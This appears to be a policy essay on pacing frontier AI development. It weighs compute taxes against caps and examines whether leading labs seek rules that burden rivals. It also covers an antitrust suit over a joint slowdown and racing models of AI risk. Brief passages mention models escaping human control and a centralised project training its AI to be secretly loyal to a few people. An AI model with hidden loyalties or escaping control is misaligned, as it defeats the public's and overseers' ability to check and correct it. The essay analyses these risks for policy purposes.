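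One reply is that long restrictions also slow the hardware progress behind the overhang. Chipmakers improve partly through experience and large-scale production, so weaker demand should slow them. If computing per dollar keeps growing at its current rate of 1.49 times a year, a dollar will buy about 7.3 times as much after five years. If weaker demand cut the rate to 1.3 times a year, a dollar would buy only 3.7 times as much, and the hardware part of the overhang would be about half as large.

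*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* makes this argument cautiously, because the result depends on how chipmakers and cloud companies respond. A current shortage of chips could also reduce the overhang, since demand might stay above supply even under a restriction, but chipmakers would then have little reason to slow down.

The reply does not cover algorithms, which could matter far more. If efficiency kept improving 2.7 times a year, each FLOP would achieve about 140 times as much after five years. A limit on research compute would slow this growth much more than a limit on final training runs alone. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) therefore recommends that any limit on the models themselves come with limits on research into better methods.

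### Is an early delay worth as much as a late one?

Time to prepare may be most useful shortly before AI becomes dangerous, a period Calero Forero calls a critical window. Researchers can then study models similar to the ones they fear, and use those models to help with safety work. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, proposed a six-month pause on training. Calero Forero criticises the proposal because it would have provided extra time when people knew much less about the risks.

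A constant tax delays the window but does not lengthen it. Suppose the window begins when a developer has a quarter of the compute needed for a dangerous model. If compute quadruples every year, the window lasts 12 months. Under a constant 100% tax, it starts six months later and still lasts 12 months. If lawmakers repeal the tax just before the window starts, the overhang could make the window shorter than it would have been without the tax.

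To lengthen the window, a government has to reduce the growth rate while the window is open. Cutting growth from 4 times a year to 2 times a year would make the window last two years. If *e* is 1, the tax would have to rise from zero to 300% over those two years. Few legislatures would raise a tax that fast, and they would probably not know when the window had opened.

An early delay still gives lawmakers time to write rules and hire inspectors, and gives slower kinds of safety research a chance to produce results. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang does more harm than good only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained now. A government could also avoid most of the jump in progress by lifting its restriction gradually.

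More time in the window can also add risks, because criminals or foreign governments have longer to steal a dangerous model and more companies have time to build their own. Calero Forero accepts that a complete pause could still be right if danger would appear suddenly and nobody could predict it.

### A tax or a cap?

A tax fixes the price of compute but not the quantity, and a cap does the reverse. Suppose a developer would buy $14 billion of compute a year without restrictions, and the government wants to reduce this to $10 billion. The government believes *e* is 1, so it considers a 40% tax.

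| Actual response to price | Compute bought under the 40% tax, before tax | Compute bought under the cap | Tax that would have the same effect as the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.5 | $11.8 billion | $10 billion | 96% |
| *e* = 1 | $10 billion | $10 billion | 40% |
| *e* = 2 | $7.1 billion | $10 billion | 18% |

Growth makes the difference larger. If the developer's demand quadruples the following year and *e* is 1, it buys $40 billion of compute under the same tax. The cap still limits it to $10 billion, which is now as severe as a 460% tax. A government has to keep raising a tax to have the same effect, or keep relaxing a cap to avoid stopping growth altogether.

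The economist Martin Weitzman analysed the choice between a tax and a cap in 1974. When a regulator is unsure what a restriction will cost, a cap is better if going slightly over the limit would do much more harm, and a tax is better if harm rises slowly but the cost of cutting back rises steeply. A cap would therefore suit AI better if models could escape human control beyond some level of compute, but nobody knows where that level is, and it falls as algorithms improve. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP per training run, which Calero Forero uses as an example, would not have affected most of the Claude models released in 2026.

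OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers limit model performance instead. They would agree not to lower pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, below a certain level until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on behalf of Anthropic but names three drawbacks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, describes two: developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers, and they could use the delay to find better training methods.

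The first problem could be serious. According to Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Developers could also manipulate the test. Larsen and colleagues point out that a very capable model that never used the letter Z would get an infinitely bad score on ordinary text. They still support the proposal, because auditors would probably notice such an obvious trick and could improve the standard over time.

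Governments could also limit research by controlling how developers divide their compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government might enforce by making companies use all their compute to run existing models. Incumbents would keep earning money from their customers during the pause, but a laboratory with nothing to sell might run out of money before the pause ended.

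## Do established developers push for rules that burden their rivals?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked governments for binding rules on frontier AI. The record since 2023 gives little support to critics' suspicion that they want to burden smaller competitors. The two companies have mostly backed rules that exempt small developers, and several large developers have fought rules they could easily have afforded. The main exception is their support for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Four leading developers are also being sued for allegedly agreeing to slow down together, which is nearly the opposite accusation.

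### Regulatory capture

In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually get the regulation they want, and that it mainly benefits them. Economists call this regulatory capture. An industry can, for example, seek protection from newcomers. Stigler pointed out that the American agency that licensed airlines had not let any new major carrier start since it was created in 1938.

In theory, the companies that gain from a rule have more reason to lobby than the customers who pay for it. Suppose a rule earns five companies an extra $1 billion each and costs 200 million customers $25 each. The companies will hire lobbyists, but few customers will write a letter over $25. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects this imbalance to let companies like Google and Facebook shape the laws meant to restrain them.

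In this broad sense, almost any outcome counts as capture, because an industry that defeats a law also gets the regulation it wants. Critics of AI developers make a narrower accusation, that the developers ask for costly rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them. The best evidence would be an internal document stating that aim. A large developer's support for a rule with a high fixed cost and no size threshold would also be evidence for the accusation. Asking for exemptions for small companies, opposing costly rules, or proposing costs that fall mainly on the leading developers would count against it.

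Ball warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a fixed threshold eventually covers smaller companies too, so an established developer that supports one may still be pushing for rules that burden its rivals.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Does it fit the accusation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for the most capable models, 2023 | Proposed them | Called for compulsory testing and audits | Partly, though OpenAI wanted to exempt less capable models |
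| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed it | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Not for OpenAI |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Asked the state to accept compliance with European or federal rules instead | Endorsed it | No, because small developers escape most of the duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Later praised it as a model for a federal law | Criticised an early version, then supported the law | No, for the same reason |
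| Federal override of state laws, 2026 | Wants Congress to adopt the states' main rules, then override them | Opposes an override without a strict federal law | Unclear |
| Taxes, 2026 | Suggested higher taxes on capital and possibly on automated work | Suggested taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains tax | No, because the leaders would probably pay the most |

The accusation that established developers push for such rules became common after May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI. A week later, OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold should not need licences or audits. Time magazine then reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act.

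By May 2025, Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. If OpenAI had wanted licences to keep rivals out, it would have had more reason to want them then, after DeepSeek showed how cheaply a follower could catch up. Altman's change of position is easier to explain by politics, since the new administration was hostile to AI regulation.

SB 1047 was a better test, because it was an actual bill. It would have required safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut a model down, but only for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although they could have paid for compliance far more easily than a newcomer. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then a newcomer, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

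Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had mixed feelings about SB 1047. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that a rigid list of requirements can easily lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter little. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark also warned in 2025 that the fines in the first version of the RAISE Act could endanger smaller companies, a concern that a company trying to burden its rivals would have had no reason to raise.

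In June 2026, OpenAI published a plan for a federal law that would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test frontier models before release, but would not let it block them. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI promises to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups without defining a threshold or saying who pays for compliance. Audits and tests could therefore act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up just as it reaches the frontier. OpenAI also wants the centre to develop its tests with the companies whose models it will test, which would give incumbents influence over how strict the tests are.

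Anthropic published a stricter plan eight days later that would let the government block a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the plan would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI R&D. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance.

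The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, which California exempts from most of its duties. The $10 million compliance team from the earlier example would take only 1% of a $1 billion R&D budget, which weakens the possible criticism that the test is an attack on well-funded entrants. The power to block a release is a bigger threat to an entrant, because a laboratory with one model has nothing else to sell while it waits.

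The accusation that established developers seek rules to burden their rivals best fits their proposals on Chinese developers. In March 2025, OpenAI urged the White House to consider banning models from DeepSeek and similar Chinese companies. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the United States to tighten its limits on selling advanced chips to China. These measures raise costs for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai but not directly for OpenAI or Anthropic. Amodei's stated reason is that democracies need to stay ahead in a technology with great military power. He may be sincere, but the policy also protects Anthropic from some of its cheapest competitors.

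The companies' statements on taxes are evidence against the claim that they push for rules that burden their rivals. The 3% tax that Amodei has suggested would take about $490 million of the $16.3 billion in revenue shown in Anthropic's prospectus, nearly 50 times the cost of the compliance team. It would take almost nothing from an entrant with few sales. But Anthropic pays nothing for suggesting a tax unless Congress acts on it. In his June essay, Amodei gives no rate and mentions the tax as a way to fund a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers.

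### Where the political money went

Much of the industry's political money has gone to groups that oppose state regulation. Leading the Future, a political group founded in 2025, raised about $125 million that year. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The group wants one national rule instead of many state ones, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. By February 2026, Meta had separately set aside $65 million for state elections. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

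The capture theory predicts opposition from Andreessen Horowitz, because the firm invests in many start-ups, which such rules would likely hurt. Opposition from Brockman and Meta is harder to explain, because the theory predicts that incumbents will welcome these laws. The $125 million would also pay for the compliance team for more than 12 years, so the donors are probably less worried about today's paperwork than about liability, delays and stricter laws later.

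The Financial Times reported in 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban. A year later, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

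The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would apply its frontier rules only to developers above a revenue threshold and would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### The lawsuit over a joint slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together and improve safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California.

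Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than competition would require, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that, as further evidence, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories called for a global effort to slow automated AI development. The case had no reported ruling by early December.

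An agreement among the leading developers to limit R&D spending would harm customers but help smaller rivals, who could catch up. The leaders could still profit from it, because each spends heavily to keep pace with the others. If OpenAI had cut its 2025 R&D spending by a tenth, it would have saved $1.9 billion.

American antitrust law bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because the companies promise not to develop or release products. A pause works best if each company commits firmly, lets others check that it complies and faces penalties for cheating, but these features would also help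 a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

Safety may not be a defence even if a court weighs the benefits. Engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected this in 1978 as an attack on the purpose of antitrust law. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic, but a company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

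A tax or statute doesn't raise this problem, because each company obeys the law or responds to the higher price on its own. Companies may even lobby together for a law they hope will destroy their competitors. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1965 in *Pennington*, the mining case that Salop and Scheffman discuss. Large developers can therefore legally campaign for a rule that small ones can't afford to follow, while a private agreement to slow themselves down could be illegal.

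The subscribers don't object to companies slowing down individually or asking the government for regulation. To win, they will have to prove that the four companies made an agreement, and that the companies' leaders did more than endorse the same idea in public.

### The request for an exemption

Amodei's September essay asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one to begin safety work. Some senators had already tried to attach an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

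Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October, the Trump administration described the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

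An exemption could create a "moat", or barrier against rivals, if the leading developers used their talks to set a safety standard that smaller companies couldn't meet. If they agreed only to slow their own research, it would be easier for rivals to compete.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but wanted guidance from regulators, such as a letter telling companies in advance whether officials would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that reduce competition. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that developers already have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests. Ball suggests that developers exchange information through a government or private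 body instead of directly.

### Self-interest, sincerity or one national rule?

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about SB 1047, SB 53, the federal override and whether a government should be able to block a model. They compete with the same smaller companies, so if both wanted to burden those companies, they should have taken similar positions.

A wish for one national rule best explains OpenAI's record. In 2025 the company asked California to accept compliance with other rules in place of its own, and in 2026 it asked Congress to override the states. These requests are self-interested, but they need not hurt entrants, since a start-up with few lawyers would also rather follow one law than several. The greater risk is to safety. Khan warns that Congress might cancel the state laws years before the new federal tests are ready, leaving little regulation in between.

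Sincere concern explains more of Anthropic's record. The company has defended state laws that cost it money, and has asked for the government to have the power to stop its products. However, a reputation for safety may also attract customers and investors. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised the idea of a slowdown days after it filed confidentially to sell shares, and that critics have long accused it of "doom marketing".

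A company can believe in a rule and also profit from it, so its public statements can't show which motive explains its support. It would be more revealing to see whether Anthropic still supported mandatory testing after a regulator had delayed one of its models by several months.

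## Is it safer to have fewer frontier developers?

If higher costs force some developers to close and stop others from starting, the remaining ones face less competition. In most economic models of an AI race, less competition leads developers to take more care. The benefit depends on which developers leave, though. If only one or two remained, they would hold a great deal of power, and few outsiders could check it.

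### The 2013 racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams do no harm. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

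Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how able it or its rivals are. A team that gives up a little safety is more likely to win, but it adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in *n*. The two effects balance when

chance of disaster = 1 − *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or zero if the result is negative. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting corners.

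The table applies the paper's formulas with an enmity of 0.5. Dropping all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in ability when *µ* is 1, but only a sixth of that gap when *µ* is 6.

| What each team knows | *µ* = 1, two teams | *µ* = 1, five teams | *µ* = 6, two teams | *µ* = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
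| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, having more teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Teams that know nothing about anyone's ability are never more dangerous than teams that know something, so the researchers warn that information can increase risk.

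When every team's ability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60%, and doubling the lead lowers it to 20%. If the third team gives up, the chance stays the same. By this logic, a legal duty that closes small developers would do little to reduce the danger of a race between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Calero Forero's research tax and cap could even increase that danger by letting followers catch up.

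### What newer models add

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a period in which AI systems increasingly speed up AI research. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to use for that research, and a catastrophe at any one developer ruins all of them.

| Developers | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 28 months | 53% |
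| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule on research | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for three racing developers are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition to match them. If the assumed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. In both cases the rule removes most of the assumed risk, and at the higher risk it lowers it far more than removing one competitor does.

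Taking money away from developers can also make them less safe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed. But giving each firm more resources can raise or lower the risk, depending on how many firms there are. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then invest in both safety and speed. A tax that drove out some firms and left the rest with less money could therefore lose some of the safety benefit of having fewer firms.

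Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study the price of compute directly. Their developers divide compute between performance and safety. More safety compute makes a disaster less likely, but better performance makes safety harder to achieve:

odds of avoiding a disaster ∝ (safety compute)^*α* × (performance)^−*θ*

performance ∝ (performance compute)^*β*

For identical developers, a higher price improves safety only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and a tax makes a developer halve both kinds of compute. Its odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19% if *θ* is 1.5, but worsen by 16% if *θ* is 0.5. It is uncertain which case is closer to reality, because Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how safety grows with compute than on how performance does.

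Higher costs may be most dangerous when they leave some developers behind without forcing them to close. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a racing game made riskier choices when they were losing. A game is weak evidence about companies, which have lawyers, regulators and reputations to consider.

### Oversight and agreement

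Fewer developers are easier to supervise. The EU's 36-person evaluation unit would have about seven people per developer if there were five developers, but fewer than one if there were fifty. Fewer developers also mean fewer chances for something to go wrong. If each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one did would be 14% with three developers and 40% with ten. The real difference is probably smaller, because developers use similar methods and may share flaws, and because small developers tend to train weaker models.

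Agreements should also be easier to reach with fewer developers. Five developers form 10 pairs that have to trust each other, while fifteen form 105. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that two firms may slow down without government intervention. In their model, a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, and it would end both firms' profits. Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, the leader can find it worthwhile to pause until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

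Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict the 2013 warning about information, but teams in the older model choose their safety level once, while firms in the newer one keep reacting to each other. The newer assumption better fits an industry in which companies release several models a year, so openness about unreleased models would probably help an agreement hold.

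Voluntary agreements have so far not addressed the speed of AI development. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits. Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race because it doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

### Power in fewer hands

The main argument against having fewer developers is that it concentrates power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the extreme case, in which one project replaces all the developers in Western countries. Nobody else would have similar technology, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models to the public. It would also work closely with the US government, which would remove another independent centre of power.

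The paper's main concern is a coup. A few people in control of a single project could train its models to be secretly loyal to them, and there would be no competing developers with the expertise to detect this and a commercial reason to expose it. Competition can also encourage safety, since companies publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals and examine each other's products for faults.

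How much this matters depends partly on whether a leader can stay ahead. RAND describes two views. In one, rivals copy and invest until the leader's early advantage disappears, as they have with most technologies. In the other, advanced AI lets the leader keep its advantage permanently. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme version of the second view, in which AI progress becomes so fast that the first project to build general AI effectively becomes a world government.

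When many organizations depend on a few AI systems, one bug could also disrupt many of them at once. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) give the example of banks and hospitals in *AI Safety and Competition*. Having more developers reduces this risk only if their models differ. With fewer developers, customers and governments would also lose bargaining power. A hospital can leave a supplier that raises its prices or changes its terms only if it has another to switch to.

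The effect on theft is less clear. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and more money to guard them, but it would also be a more valuable target. Forethought thinks centralising development in one project is probably harmful on balance, but is very unsure. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes ways to make such a project safer and warns that a careless one could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

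These arguments are much weaker against a fall from six developers to four, which is a more likely result of a tax or legal duty. Four companies can still expose each other's faults and compete for customers. The concern is more immediate for start-ups. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports that critics fear a slowdown would strengthen the leading developers just as many others are trying to catch up.

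### Do costs fall hardest on careful developers?

A company that obeys the law pays its taxes and delays a model when a test goes badly, but a careless company may hide its research, and a foreign one may be outside the government's jurisdiction. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that attempts to slow AI are likely to penalise the developers most concerned about safety. For example, limits on companies that say they are building general AI might miss others that build equally powerful systems but call them tools.

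Lawmakers have largely avoided the problem in Shah's example. The European, Californian and New York laws apply to models above a compute threshold, whatever their developers call them. Legal duties can also cost careful developers less, since they have often done much of the required work already. But a tax is no lower for these developers unless the law gives them credit for that work.

Enforcement matters more than how the rules are worded. A 10% compute tax would cost the hypothetical $500 million developer $35 million a year. If a developer that evades the tax has a one in five chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $175 million to make evasion unprofitable on average. Authorities could catch more evaders by checking developers' reports against the records of the companies that rent them chips.

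In Gan's model, a rule still reduces risk if only one of the three developers obeys it and the others evade it. When one developer cuts its research to the level the rule sets, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction when all three obey. But all three developers are equally dangerous in the model. The benefit would be smaller, and might disappear, if the one that slowed down had been the most careful.

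Jensen and colleagues found that lowering compute costs for a developer that is only slightly more careful than its rival often makes a disaster more likely, because the rival cuts corners to keep up. If one developer is far more careful, helping it is usually better than helping its rival.

Rules can also make a careful company work on the wrong problem. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* illustrates this with an invented story. A manager tells a safety researcher to stop looking for dangerous abilities in a new model and fix its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, because the regulator won't approve the model otherwise. The story matches Amodei's worry about rigid lists of requirements, but it isn't evidence that this happens.

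### Barnett's case against slowing AI by any means

In late 2022, digital artists were raising money for a lobbyist to seek stricter copyright rules, and some people worried about AI catastrophe wanted to support them. Barnett (2022) argued in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* that slowing AI is not enough reason to support a measure.

AI progress depends on compute, data and algorithms, and if a law restricts one, developers will rely more on the others. Barnett mainly argues that different restrictions lead to different kinds of AI, some of which may be easier to control. If developers could train only on works whose copyright had expired, their models might resemble a person from more than 95 years ago. Researchers might also lose data they need for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A poor law may also be difficult to replace with a better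 one.

Other researchers debated these claims in the comments on the essay. Quintin Pope agreed with Barnett, arguing that models learn human values by imitating what people write, so training on fewer people's writing might teach those values less well. Jaime Sevilla doubted that copyright law would obstruct alignment research, because the most useful data, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, is mostly not public. But Sevilla thought stricter copyright could backfire in another way, because companies would have more reason to build large datasets and sell them to developers if they could enforce their rights over them.

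Lauro Langosco replied that restricting data would clearly slow AI, while any harm to alignment research was speculative. Another commenter argued that the harm to alignment research should be compared with the harm to riskier work. A rule that slows alignment research by 5% and riskier work by 20% could still be worth having. This is a good answer to the claim about research data, but it doesn't address the risk that a poor law would be hard to change.

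Vanessa Kosoy distinguished three amounts of compute and data:

- The smallest is enough to build a dangerous AI with much better algorithms than today's and no attempt at alignment.
- A larger amount is enough to build an aligned AI with those better algorithms.
- The largest is enough to produce a dangerous AI by brute force, with methods like today's.

If this order is right, the best limit lies between the second and third amounts, because it blocks the brute-force route but still allows an aligned AI. A limit below the first amount gains time, but if a government then relaxes it gradually, developers will be able to build a dangerous AI before they can build an aligned one. Kosoy was unsure of the order, and nobody knows the actual amounts, so the argument is a reason for caution about very strict limits but can't be used to set one.

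Copyright has not yet caused the shortage Barnett feared, and the ruling in Anthropic's case allowed training on purchased books. Barnett also expected better chances to regulate catastrophic risk directly, and California and the EU have since passed laws that do so. He made an exception if very powerful AI was less than five years away, when he thought even a badly designed law might be worth supporting. Those five years end in December 2027, so the exception is harder to dismiss now than when he wrote.

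### Is it honest to back a law for another reason?

Barnett also thought that such alliances might be mildly dishonest, and preferred to ask people openly to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. But people regularly support the same law for different reasons, and a campaigner who says, "I want this privacy law because it will also slow AI," is not deceiving anyone. The campaigner would be deceptive if they talked only about privacy and hid the wish for delay from voters or allies.

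Hidden aims cause trouble when someone finds a cheaper way to comply. If new software protected personal data at a tenth of the previous cost, people who wanted privacy would be pleased, but a campaigner who secretly wanted delay would have a reason to oppose it that they couldn't admit. A similar conflict could arise when a charity pays artists' legal costs, if a developer offers the artists a good settlement and the charity wants the case to continue. The artists can protect themselves only if they know what the charity wants and keep the right to settle.

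Openness also has drawbacks. An artists' group may not want a connection with people who predict human extinction, and a developer's lawyers could use the charity's stated aim to discredit the case. Langosco proposed campaigning for measures that both sides want. One such measure might be a rule requiring developers to disclose their training data, since artists could find out whether a company had used their work and safety researchers could study what a model had learned. The rule would slow AI much less than a ban on using the data.
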